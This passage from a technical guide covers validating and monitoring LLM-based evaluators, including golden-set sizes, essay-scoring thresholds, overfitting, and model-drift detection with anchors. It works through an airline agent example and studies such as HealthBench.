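With 40 failures, the airline's test would also reject most new prompts that are exactly as good as the old one. If such a prompt gave a different verdict from the old one on 22.5% of failures, as this one did, it would meet the five-point tolerance only about 16% of the time.

To give an equally good prompt an 80% chance of passing, the golden set needs roughly

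*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *D* / *t*²

failures, where *D* is the share of failures on which the two prompts differ and *t* is the tolerance. The first number in the bracket comes from the 5% risk of admitting a prompt whose true loss equals the tolerance, and the second from the 80% chance of admitting an equally good one. With *D* = 0.225 and *t* = 0.05, *n* is about 560. A ten-point tolerance would need only 140. If the new prompt were really two points better, about 280 would be enough for the five-point tolerance.

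Medical trials use similar numbers. The plan for *Clinical Validation of Multiparametric Ultrasound for Detecting Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer* called for 350 patients, with a five-point margin and an expected disagreement between the two scanning methods on 10% of patients. Its limit on false positives was stricter, at 2.5%.

Few golden sets for evaluators are that large. Zeloni and colleagues require at least 100 cases before an evaluator's scores may influence important decisions, with at least 30% in the rarer class, so a set could contain as few as 30 failures. But they also require the lower end of the interval to reach the standard. A guide by Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring language-model applications, recommends "Ship" for an evaluator that caught 13 of 14 positive cases, because 93% exceeds the guide's 90% threshold. An evaluator with a true recall of 80%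 would do at least that well about one time in five.

The airline can get more evidence from each label by having people label only the episodes on which the two prompts disagree. It runs both prompts on a month's 1,000 flagged episodes, which contain about 360 failures. At the rates seen on the golden set, the prompts would disagree on about 81 of the failures and 36 of the good episodes. People label those 117 without knowing which prompt gave which verdict, then count the failures that only the new prompt caught and those that only the old one caught. A new prompt as good as the old one would then meet the five-point tolerance about 64% of the time instead of 16%.

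This method measures only the difference between the prompts, so the airline still needs the golden set to check the floors. It also leaves out the unflagged episodes, which contain an estimated half of all failures.

### Setting the tolerance from noise and cost

Repeated runs of the old prompt show how much the results vary when nothing has changed. In the earlier repeatability example, 12 of the 40 failures received mixed verdicts over five runs. If six of them split four to one and six split three to two, two runs will differ on six failures on average. The difference in fail recall between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4 episodes, which is about six percentage points.

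If the airline skipped the lower bound and rejected any prompt whose measured fail recall fell by more than five points, it would reject an identical prompt about 15% of the time. Averaging five runs of each prompt would cut the standard deviation to less than three points. If majority votes across runs also lowered disagreement between the prompts from 22.5% to 10% of failures, the airline would need about 250 labelled failures instead of 560.

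Noise limits how small a loss the test can detect, but the acceptable loss depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The new prompt would spare the airline about 406 false alarms a month but miss 54 more failures, so it is worthwhile only if a missed failure does less than 7.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. A false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes, while a forbidden cancellation that goes undetected may cost the airline a refund and conceal a fault that affects other customers, so the new prompt is probably not worth adopting.

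By the same arithmetic, if the airline can bear 36 more missed failures a month out of 720, its tolerance is five percentage points. The tolerance can differ by criterion. In Google's guide *Build an expert judge*, published by Chrome for Developers, the evaluator should catch every toxic slogan even if it flags some harmless ones, but it should balance the two kinds of error when judging whether a slogan suits a brand.

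### Thresholds from essay scoring

Teams without cost figures can start from the thresholds that testing companies use for essay-scoring software. The best known come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*:

- Quadratic weighted kappa, or the correlation, between software and people should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two people.
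- The average scores of software and people should differ by no more than 0.15 standard deviations.

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) explains the first threshold. At a correlation of 0.70, the software's scores account for about half of the variance in human scores, since 0.70² is 0.49. The second threshold allows for essays that are hard for people to score consistently. The third limits how severe or lenient the software can be.

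The thresholds are widely used. Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* describes how the state's contractor applied them to software that scores school reading and writing tests, using answers it had held back from training. The state scored nearly 9.7 million answers that spring with a combination of software and people. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), a study of language models that grade essays, still cites 0.70 as the acceptable level.

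These numbers are conventions, however. In *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014) call the choice of a kappa threshold "rather arbitrary". The thresholds can also miss serious errors. Casabianca and colleagues report a test question on which the software predicted the underlying human score poorly, even though its kappa was 0.86 and its average score was almost identical to the human average.

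The airline's new prompt meets the first two thresholds. Its kappa of 0.75 exceeds 0.70 and equals the kappa between the two labellers in the earlier example. It narrowly misses the third because it passes 86% of episodes and people pass 80%, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 for the old prompt. The essay thresholds therefore give only a faint sign that the new prompt is too lenient. Fail recall shows the problem clearly, so an evaluator of rare failures needs a separate threshold for fail recall.

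### Reading the changed verdicts

The airline's reviewer reads the 18 episodes where the two prompts gave different verdicts, starting with the six failures that the new prompt missed. In four of them, the agent cancelled a ticket shortly after the 24-hour limit, and the evaluator's written reason is that this was a minor departure from procedure. In the other two, the verdict changes back to a fail when the reviewer runs the new prompt again.

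No one could have found the cause from the statistics, but the remedy is now fairly clear. The engineer adds to the prompt that the conditions for cancellation are never minor. The reviewer should also read the episodes where the verdict changed from wrong to right, since an evaluator can reach the correct verdict for a bad reason.

### Overfitting the golden set

A prompt rewritten to fix particular mistakes gradually comes to fit the golden set, and so does one chosen only for its score. Suppose the team tries 20 rewordings that all have a true fail recall of 75%, and any two of them differ on 22.5% of the failures. On the 40 labelled failures, the best of the 20 will score about 85% on average, so the team would record a ten-point improvement even though that prompt is no better than the others.

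Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how large this effect can be in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* (2015). They generated data with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no method could predict the labels better than chance. An imaginary analyst had 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 as a holdout, a set reserved for testing. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets and combined 500 of them. The resulting model was over 63% accurate on the holdout but 50% accurate on new data. Hardt gives the same warning in *The reusable holdout* (2015) about benchmarks that companies use internally to approve changes before release.

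After its evaluator misses one case, Langfuse's guide recommends editing the prompt and running it again on the same 35 items to confirm that the number of misses drops. This checks whether the edit worked on a known case, but it is not an independent test.

The basic remedy is to test finished prompts on held-out items. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a project in which language models predict the results of website experiments, logged such tests, with the criteria for each test fixed in advance. One version written by an automatic prompt optimiser gained 16.7 points on held-out items but met only three of its four criteria. The next version, a day later, failed on the held-out items and did worse on material from elsewhere. Another prompt met separate criteria for each class of item, but its kappa over the whole collection was close to zero.

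The team should also limit how much it learns from the held-out part. Suppose a colleague runs the test and reports only "admitted" or "rejected", so that the prompt's author learns nothing else from a rejection, and the team stops at the first admission. If each test has a 5% chance of admitting a prompt that is too much worse, five attempts carry a total risk of at most 25%. Testing each attempt at the 1% level would reduce the total to 5%, but would require more failures. Nobody should read the changed verdicts in the held-out part until the team has made its decision. Episodes whose verdicts someone has read belong with the development set.

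### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that allows many more looks at the same holdout. The analyst works freely on the training set but can consult the holdout only through the algorithm:

1. The analyst submits a question, such as the accuracy of a new model.
2. The algorithm calculates the answer on both sets.
3. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds a little random noise, it returns the training-set answer. The analyst learns only that the model has not noticeably overfitted.
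4. Otherwise, it returns the holdout answer with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single example can influence the answers, so the analyst cannot gradually fit the model to the holdout. In the experiment with random labels, the algorithm prevented the false 63% accuracy. According to Hardt, the number of times a holdout can be reused grows roughly with the square of its size.

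The method needs far more data than the 20 failures in the airline's held-out part. For the guarantee to hold, the holdout's size must be at least proportional to ln(*m*/β)/τ², where *m* is the number of questions, τ the permitted error and β the chance of exceeding it. For ten questions about fail recall, with an error of five points and a 5% risk, that expression comes to about 2,100 failures, before including a constant factor and an allowance for the budget.

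### A release test with fresh items

For a small team, testing on new labelled items is a more practical safeguard. Chrome for Developers recommends a "final exam" on 15 to 20 fresh examples. A test of that size can expose gross overfitting, but if a fifth of the examples are failures, it includes only three or four failures.

Roy (2026), in *Beyond Omission*, ran a larger test before using an evaluator to score answers in English, Bengali and a mixture of the two. The evaluator checked whether each answer contained the information the task required and whether it made unsupported claims. Roy set three thresholds in advance: a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80 on the required information, exact agreement on at least 90% of the critical items, and exact agreement on every safety check.

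The first version met the first two thresholds easily but agreed on only 25 of 30 safety checks. All seven of its disputed judgements came from gaps in its instructions, such as a missing definition of a "material" error. Roy rewrote the instructions, left the rubric and thresholds unchanged, and froze the new version before creating any new test items. On 88 fresh items, it agreed on 95 of 99 safety checks and so failed again.

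A reviewer then rescored the eight disputed items blind, mixed with twelve undisputed ones. Six of the disputed gold labels changed, all towards the evaluator's verdict, and the evaluator now met every threshold. The undisputed items kept their scores, which suggests the reviewer was consistent. But as Roy acknowledges, the procedure could not reveal errors that the reviewer and evaluator shared, and the result without the label changes is still 95 out of 99. Even 99 out of 99 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%.

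The evaluator did slightly worse on real answers. In a later sample of 60, it agreed with a reviewer on 93% of the checks for unsupported claims, and it was wrong in two of the four disagreements. Its alpha for Bengali was 0.77. The fresh items were still useful because they showed that the rewritten instructions had helped with new cases. The airline should draw its own fresh items from recent episodes.

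### Replacing the old error rates

When a new prompt does pass, the team has to replace the old recalls it uses to correct the pass rate. Suppose the airline had released the second prompt and kept using the first prompt's recalls. With a true pass rate of 92.8%, the more lenient evaluator would pass 94.6% of episodes, and correcting that with the old recalls would give 99.4%. The reported failure rate would fall from 7.2% to 0.6% without any change in the agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) also warns against reusing old recalls when the agent changes and the evaluator stays the same.

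## Detecting changes in the underlying model or the workload

A release test covers the changes a team makes itself. An evaluator can also start to score differently with the same prompt if the provider changes the model or the servers that run it. An unchanged evaluator also becomes less accurate if it starts to receive episodes of a kind it judges badly.

### How an unchanged prompt starts to score differently

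Many model names are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer model at any time. In its *Changelog* for 24 November 2026, OpenAI lists a new model behind the name "chat-latest" and says it will update it regularly. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine providers disclose about such changes. All nine offered dated or numbered names, but only five documented names that customers can pin to one snapshot, a fixed copy of a model. Only two published a list of the snapshots behind their aliases. The model behind the alias "deepseek-chat" changed across ten documented releases in 19 months.

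A pinned model snapshot can still behave differently when the servers that run it change. In August 2025, a routing fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that this affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. In December 2024, Anthropic had also found that its software for one type of chip occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, which could turn an evaluator's stable "pass" into a "fail". Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting in 2025.

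*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for unannounced changes. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour for over four months to 189 endpoints (each a single model served by a single provider) and checked whether the probabilities of the most likely next tokens shifted from one day to the next. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI. The method costs cents a year per endpoint and can detect a single step of extra training. However, it works only if the service returns token probabilities, which OpenAI no longer provides for its GPT-6 models, and it cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also doesn't show whether the evaluator's verdicts would change, so a team still has to rescore real episodes.

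Providers eventually retire pinned models. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to its *Model deprecations*. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 and will retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Amazon Bedrock, which also sells access to Claude, sets its own retirement dates. The API also changes, and Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 extends the ban on setting the temperature to every model.

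### Twelve essay graders and five version changes

Sunkavalli measured how much changing the model can affect the scores. The study fixed its hypotheses and tests in advance and used 2,377 school essays and 12 models from four providers. Of the essays, 977 were in Portuguese and scored on the 1,000-point scale of ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The other 1,400 were in English. Each model graded each essay three times, and the model calls cost about $460 in total.

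On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 below. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation ignores constant differences. On the English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest model averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the averages of two trained people differed by about 1%. Some of that contrast may come from comparing 11 models with only two people, but on a measure that allows for this, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

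The study included five pairs of older and newer models, all compared on the Portuguese essays:

| Change of model | Shift in average score | Correlation with people | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
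| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five shifts in severity were larger than chance could explain. Correlation did not fall in any of them, so a team tracking only correlation would have seen Sonnet 4.6 as a slight improvement, even though its scores dropped by 133 points.

Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs, and the result for Llama was inconclusive. This refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity shifts but kappa stays the same. Contrary to a second prediction, correcting the models for severity did not change their ranking by kappa more than chance would, although the test could have detected only large reversals.

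These pairs are separately named models, so they show how much repointing an alias could matter, but not how often providers do it. All the models ran on Amazon Bedrock, and the study cannot separate the effect of a new model from the effect of the servers it runs on.

Sunkavalli periodically had every model score the same 12 essays at temperature zero. In one of these checks, all 12 requests to Claude Sonnet 4 failed. The model had become unavailable partway through the study, so it has no English results. Failed requests are easy to notice, so this doesn't show that 12 essays would reveal a subtler change.

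### What recalibration and repetition repaired

Sunkavalli then tested several remedies, mostly on the data already collected. These tests were not in the original plan and count as exploratory.

Subtracting each model's average offset, measured on 100 human-scored essays, reduced its typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. With an offset measured on only ten essays, the error fell to 167. The remaining error is mostly each model's own disagreement with people about particular essays, which subtracting an offset can't remove. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh model wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the adjustment. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. A single offset also works poorly if a model's harshness varies with essay quality. On two of the four sets of English essays, the models were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones.

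Repeated calls helped little, because nine models were consistent enough by the study's standard with one call per essay, and the other three needed two. Accuracy remained the weak point, since the best model's error was smaller than the gap between two trained people on only one of the four English sets.

Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated calls, depending on the model, but changed average severity by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

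The study also examined halo, the tendency of a general impression to influence every sub-score. When six of the cheaper models scored each criterion in a separate call, the median correlation between sub-scores, after accounting for essay quality, fell from 0.31 to 0.16. It is unclear whether models show more halo than people. The planned comparison suggested that they might, but it used different essays and rubrics for models and people, and a later comparison on the same essays suggested the opposite.

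### Telling a changed evaluator from a changed agent

Suppose the airline's evaluator passed 88% of episodes last month and 80% this month. The agent may have become worse, the evaluator stricter or the requests harder. To check whether the evaluator changed, the airline can have it rescore anchors, which are old episodes with gold labels. Their traces are frozen, so changes in the agent or the requests can't affect them. If the evaluator's verdicts on the anchors shift by more than its usual noise, the evaluator has changed.

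An agent can change while its evaluator stays the same, even if both use the same model. In March and April 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding agent, Claude Code, and introduced a bug that erased earlier reasoning. It also added an instruction to keep replies short, which hurt coding quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to these changes, which also affected its toolkit for building agents but not its API. An airline agent built with that toolkit might have got worse while an evaluator that called the model through the API scored as before.

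Anchors are most informative alongside fresh human labels from a random sample of current episodes:

| Evaluator's pass rate in production | Verdicts on anchors | People's pass rate on new episodes | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Falls | Worse agent or harder requests |
| Falls | Harsher | Steady | Changed evaluator |
| Falls | Steady | Steady | New kinds of episode that the evaluator misjudges |
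| Steady | Milder | Falls | Worse agent or harder requests, hidden by a changed evaluator |

To separate a worse agent from harder requests, the airline can replay a fixed set of simulated customer requests through the current agent.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested how reliably anchors identify the cause. The tests used streams of 1,200 chatbot answers and replaced the evaluator a quarter of the way through. After every fifth answer, the current evaluator also scored one of 200 anchors. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, which raised most scores slightly, the anchors revealed the change in all 60 runs. Detection took about 500 answers, or 100 anchor scorings. With 50 anchors and one scoring every 20 answers, the anchors revealed the change in only four runs. On a second dataset, of summaries, the larger set-up succeeded in 50 of 60 runs.

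A harsher evaluator is more dangerous because it also lowers the production scores, which makes the product look worse. Li's rule therefore waits after a production alarm to see whether the anchor scores trigger one too, so the anchors have to reveal a change about as fast as the production monitor does. With a wait of 300 answers, the rule correctly attributed the alarm to the evaluator in 110 of 120 runs after Li gave the model a stricter prompt, and in all 120 runs on the summaries. In another test with too few anchors and a shorter wait, it attributed the alarm to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the evaluator had changed.

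When both alarms sound, the rule attributes the problem to the evaluator, even if the product has also got worse. The airline should therefore fix the evaluator and recalculate its production figures before ruling out a problem with the agent.

### Setting the alarm

A team that checks often will eventually see a false alarm. If the airline tests its anchors every week at the 5% level and the tests are independent, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In Li's experiments, a common method that repeats such a test after every new score raised false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

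With a fixed schedule, the airline can divide the permitted false-alarm risk among the checks. Suppose it scores the golden set five times each month and compares the average fail recall with a baseline of five earlier runs. At the noise level in the earlier repeatability example, the difference has a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Dividing a total false-alarm risk of 5% among twelve checks allows 0.42% for each, which puts the alarm threshold at about eight points in either direction. A true fall of 15 points would almost certainly trigger the alarm, but a fall of five points would trigger it in only about one month in seven. Checking pass recall as well requires a separate threshold and adds to the total false-alarm risk.

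Li's method lets a team look after every anchor. It works like a series of bets that the evaluator has changed, starting with a stake of 1. After each anchor, the program multiplies its wealth by

1 + λ(*q* − *g*)

where *g* is the gap between the evaluator's score and the human one, *q* is the average gap before monitoring began, and λ is the size of the bet, which the program sets from earlier anchors only. Both gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the evaluator has not changed, the expected multiplier is 1, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm at 20 therefore has a lifetime false-alarm risk of no more than 5%. This version detects higher scores when λ is negative and lower ones when it is positive. Li ran both for each of five criteria, ten bets in all, and raised the threshold tenfold to keep the total risk the same.

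The number of anchors needed depends on the smallest shift that matters. Sunkavalli compared old and new scores for the same 20 essays, with a false-alarm rate of about 5% per comparison, and detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus models took about 100 essays, because halving the shift roughly quadruples the number required. Weighted kappa was less sensitive and did not show whether scoring had become harsher or milder. Pass-or-fail verdicts carry less information than scores out of 1,000, so the airline will probably need more anchors than Sunkavalli did.

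### When the golden set becomes outdated

Because anchors stay fixed, they can show that the evaluator has changed but not that the work has. Suppose the airline extends its free cancellation period from 24 to 48 hours. If each anchor keeps the policy that applied when it was labelled, the evaluator can score every anchor correctly while misapplying the new rule to current customers. If the team instead has the evaluator apply the new policy to the old anchors, it will correctly pass some cancellations that people labelled as failures, and the monitor will raise a false alarm. Li acknowledges this limit and recommends periodically relabelling the anchors to the current standard.

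A golden set can also become outdated while all its labels remain correct. The airline's evaluator catches far fewer failures outside the flagged group than inside it. If the share of failures outside the group rises from half to 80%, overall fail recall drops from 53% to 36% and the corrected pass rate becomes inaccurate, even though the anchors haven't changed.

Sunkavalli's results suggest that severity can change with the type of work too. The models' severity differed between the Portuguese and English essays by as much as 0.84 standard deviations of the human scores. The cause is unclear because the language, rubric and human raters all differed, but an offset measured on one kind of work may be wrong for another.

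Detecting these problems requires new human labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix collects them for an evaluator that checks short explanations of why Netflix recommends a title. Each week, at least three people label each of about 300 explanations, and the majority verdict becomes the gold label. The sample favours recently added titles, where unfamiliar cases are most likely, and the team also checks those titles separately.

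Netflix's alarm goes off when the evaluator scores more than two standard deviations below the human raters' average, so the limit drops when raters disagree more. If three raters catch 90%, 86% and 82% of the failures, the limit for fail recall is 78%. If they catch 95%, 85% and 75%, it is 65%. This avoids penalising the evaluator in weeks when the items are hard to judge, but careless labelling lowers the limit too, so a team should also set a fixed minimum. The evaluator stayed within the limits throughout a five-week test, so Netflix has not yet used its procedure for responding to an alarm on a real one.

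Kong and colleagues also add the fresh labels to their benchmark. The airline can do the same, but it should keep its anchors separate. Otherwise, a drop in agreement could come from either the evaluator or the new episodes.

### A monitoring routine

1. Pin the model to a snapshot if the provider offers one, and set the effort level explicitly. Store the model name that the service returns with every verdict. A program can check for retirement dates, which OpenAI includes in its list of available models.
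2. Rescore the anchors every month and after any announced change. Send them through the same provider and settings as ordinary episodes, spread over the day, since a single nightly batch could miss a fault like Anthropic's misrouted requests.
3. Fix the alarm threshold in advance and write down its false-alarm risk over a year. After an alarm, run the anchors again, and treat production scores since the last normal check as provisional.
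4. Label new episodes every month. If the airline takes 25 from the flagged group and 25 from the rest, it can expect about ten failures, so it will need four months to collect 40. It should label more after a policy change or when a new type of request appears.
5. When a model nears retirement, run the old and new evaluators on the same anchors while both are available, and put the new one through the release test. Sixty days is a short time to collect missing labels.
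6. Recalibrate each version against people before comparing their scores. In Sunkavalli's data, adjusting each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 on average, but any one adjustment could still be off by about 13 points either way. A smaller change between the two periods could therefore come from the adjustment alone.

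## Who calibrates the evaluator

An evaluator's measured recalls are only as reliable as the gold labels behind them, and the people who wrote those labels make mistakes. The airline can have senior staff check the labellers, but senior staff also make mistakes, so someone ought to check them too. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, calls this an infinite monitoring chain and considers it inevitable when nobody knows the right answers and nobody wants to trust the experts' answers.

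### Where the chain can stop

Examination bodies check their raters with essays that experts have already scored. Thousands of ordinary scores then depend on a much smaller number of agreed ones, which experts can take more time over. The experts may still have agreed on a wrong score, so their scores need checking too.

Physical measurement has the same structure. An inspector checks a grocer's scale against a weight, a laboratory has compared that weight with a more accurate one, and the comparisons continue up to a national standard and, until 2019, to a metal cylinder near Paris whose mass was one kilogram by definition. Every comparison adds some uncertainty, which the laboratory states on its certificate. The grocer never learns the scale's exact error, only that it is too small to matter for selling potatoes.

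The airline can borrow both ideas. Some of its chains can end in a definition, because the airline decides what its own policy means. If the head of customer policy rules that fear of flying counts as an illness, the ruling settles the label, even if it is unwise. Physicians who grade medical advice can't settle a label this way, because their ruling cannot make the advice good for the patient.

The airline can also report how uncertain its labels are. Suppose a policy specialist relabels the 40 failures, mixed with 40 passes, without seeing any earlier verdicts, and changes two of the failures to passes. About 5% of the "fail" labels are wrong by the specialist's standard, with a 95% interval from 1% to 18%.

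Another round of checking is worth doing only if it could change a decision. The rejected second prompt newly missed six failures, four of which were plain breaches of the 24-hour rule. Even if the other two are mislabelled, the prompt still fails the five-point tolerance, so the airline can stop checking.

Code can settle some facts without a rater. In MTVA-Bench, a program checks whether the agent called the right tool. By contrast, Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their own review of the scenarios supplies no independent labels. The airline's program can subtract the booking time from the cancellation time. Someone still had to decide which times to subtract, but anyone can inspect that decision, and the program applies it the same way in every episode.

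### Choosing the labellers

For everything else, the airline has to choose people or a model:

| Labeller | Knowledge | Cost | Stake in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that builds the agent | Tools and usual faults, but often not the finer points of policy | Staff time, available at once | A good score lets the team release its work |
| One domain expert | Policy and its exceptions | High per hour, and few hours | Small, unless the expert wrote the rubric |
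| Panel of experts | The same, and where experts differ | Several times higher | Small if the members are independent |
| Crowd workers | Only what the rubric explains | Low per label, plus checks on their work | Payment per item rewards speed |
| Outside body | Methods and other companies' cases | Fees, contracts and access to customer data | It may want to be hired again |
| Stronger AI model | What its training and prompt contain | Often cents per episode | None in money, but it may favour its own family's text |

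A single expert is often the practical choice for a small team. The labels will probably be consistent, but they will include that person's habitual mistakes, and the team cannot measure how often human labellers agree. Crowd workers can judge whether a customer asked to cancel, but few would know what an insurance clause covers. An outside body is most useful when people beyond the company rely on the result. It should choose the episodes itself, because the company could otherwise give it only easy ones.

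The airline's best labellers are probably staff who handle disputed refunds. They know the policy from applying it, and they have no reason to label leniently, because a lenient evaluator would leave them with more complaints to handle. The team that builds the agent can still explain what a tool result means, but only before anyone sees the evaluator's verdicts.

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three chief physicians who had not helped write the rubrics judged 159 answers without seeing each other's verdicts or the evaluator's. The researchers then scored each physician against the other two, and a fourth physician settled the cases where those two disagreed.

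Their rule for accepting the evaluator was less strict. It could qualify by reaching the lower quartile of the three physicians' scores. That quartile lies between the lowest and middle scores, so the evaluator could pass while doing worse than two of the three physicians. It could also qualify if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average, which is easier with a small sample because the interval is wider.

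### Physicians and model graders on HealthBench

The largest comparison of a model with expert labellers comes from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of medical conversations. A model decides whether each answer meets criteria written by physicians. To check that model, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician judgements on 29,511 pairs of one answer and one criterion.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a published macro F1 of 0.709 for the original grader, GPT-4.1. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader cannot do well by always choosing the more common answer. According to OpenAI, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

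That is a modest standard, because the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking that share at random would disagree on about 35%. Differences in how strict the physicians were explain little of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in the labels to who was judging, 15.8% to the criterion, and the remaining 81.8% to the particular case and to inconsistency within one person. Dropping the votes of seven unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

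A hospital therefore could not remove much of the disagreement by choosing its physicians more carefully. It might reduce it a little by making the cases clearer and more complete. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. The airline could similarly give labellers the full booking record and the insurance terms. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

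Later comparisons give mixed results. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that a newer open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 on the same 29,511 cases, while physicians scored 0.672 against each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports that its English-language graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 on 52 cases shared with the original physician data, while physicians scored 0.728 against each other. The second comparison is weak evidence that models now score below physicians, because it is much smaller and uses different graders.

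Two graders can agree with physicians to a similar degree and still score the same model differently. Gemma's agreement with physicians, 0.698, is close to GPT-4.1's 0.709, but on one subset of HealthBench Gemma scored the same model 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had. On the full benchmark Gemma's scores were higher than OpenAI's, so no single correction would reconcile the two. Rankings may depend less on the grader. In *MedPsy* (2026), three graders gave different absolute scores but ranked the finished models in the same order.

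HealthBench thus supports using a model in place of one more physician, as long as the same model grades everything in a comparison.

### Criteria that change during labelling

HealthBench's physicians worked from criteria that others had already settled. Most teams write their own, and the criteria may change as they label. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners build evaluators for a model that extracted names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them define those criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift".

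Five of the nine participants added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entries to be proper nouns. One participant thought some outputs were acceptable but gave them bad grades only to be consistent with earlier grades.

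People could also mean different things by the same criterion. All nine wanted no hashtags in the output, but one wanted no entry for "#Nike", while another wanted the entry "Nike". Both received the same code, which searched for the hashtag character and matched only the second person's grades.

This is a problem for a fixed golden set, because early and late labels may follow different rules. Suppose the airline's labellers decide after 60 episodes that a customer who writes within 24 hours may cancel even if the agent finishes later. If three early episodes are still labelled "fail" under the old rule, an evaluator that applies the final rule perfectly can catch at most 37 of the 40 labelled failures, or 92.5%.

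Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, and compare them to law, which courts keep interpreting as new cases arrive. Their study cannot establish this, since it involved nine people in short sessions on a task that was not their own. An airline with a written policy should see its criteria change less, and the changes will probably concern gaps in the policy, such as whether to forgive a mistake that the agent corrects by itself.

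Models also apply different criteria from one comparison to the next. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had models compare several answers to the same question, two at a time. When the model wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair, contradictory verdicts fell by 16.1% on one measure and 11.0% on another, so most of the inconsistency remained.

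The airline can keep its frozen set, but it should freeze it later. Labellers can work through 40 trial episodes, revise the rubric together, and then label those 40 again from scratch. Near the end of labelling, someone mixes 20 of the earliest episodes back in without marking them as repeats. If the new labels differ from the old ones in a consistent direction, the labelling standard has shifted and the team must relabel the affected episodes.

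Later changes, like any other correction, go into a new version of the set and need a stated reason. The reason can be that a new kind of request has appeared, but not that the evaluator scored poorly.

### When one team does everything

The same engineers could write the evaluator's prompt, label the golden set and choose the tolerance. Even if they are honest, they can then put the same misunderstanding into both the prompt and the labels, and comparing the evaluator with the golden set will not reveal it.

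Suppose the engineers believe that any travel insurance permits cancellation, but the policy requires insurance that covers the customer's reason. They therefore label 12 forbidden cancellations as passes, and the evaluator passes all 12. Its measured fail recall is 30 out of 40, or 75%, but its true fail recall is 30 out of 52, or 58%. Repeated runs, citation checks and release tests would not correct this error, since they all rely on the engineers' reading of the policy.

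Calibration is less reliable when the team doing it has a stake in the result. A team that wants to release on Friday can find plausible reasons to relabel an episode that its evaluator got wrong, or to decide that a six-point loss was always tolerable.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) illustrates a subtler loss of independence. Two of its authors relabelled disputed examples of made-up content, at first without seeing each other's work. They then jointly reviewed the original labels and the predictions of two language models. If they still disagreed, a majority of five votes decided the label, with one vote each from the original label, the two authors and the two models. The models therefore helped to set some of the labels used to measure their own accuracy. If both models made the same mistake, one more vote was enough to make it the reference label.

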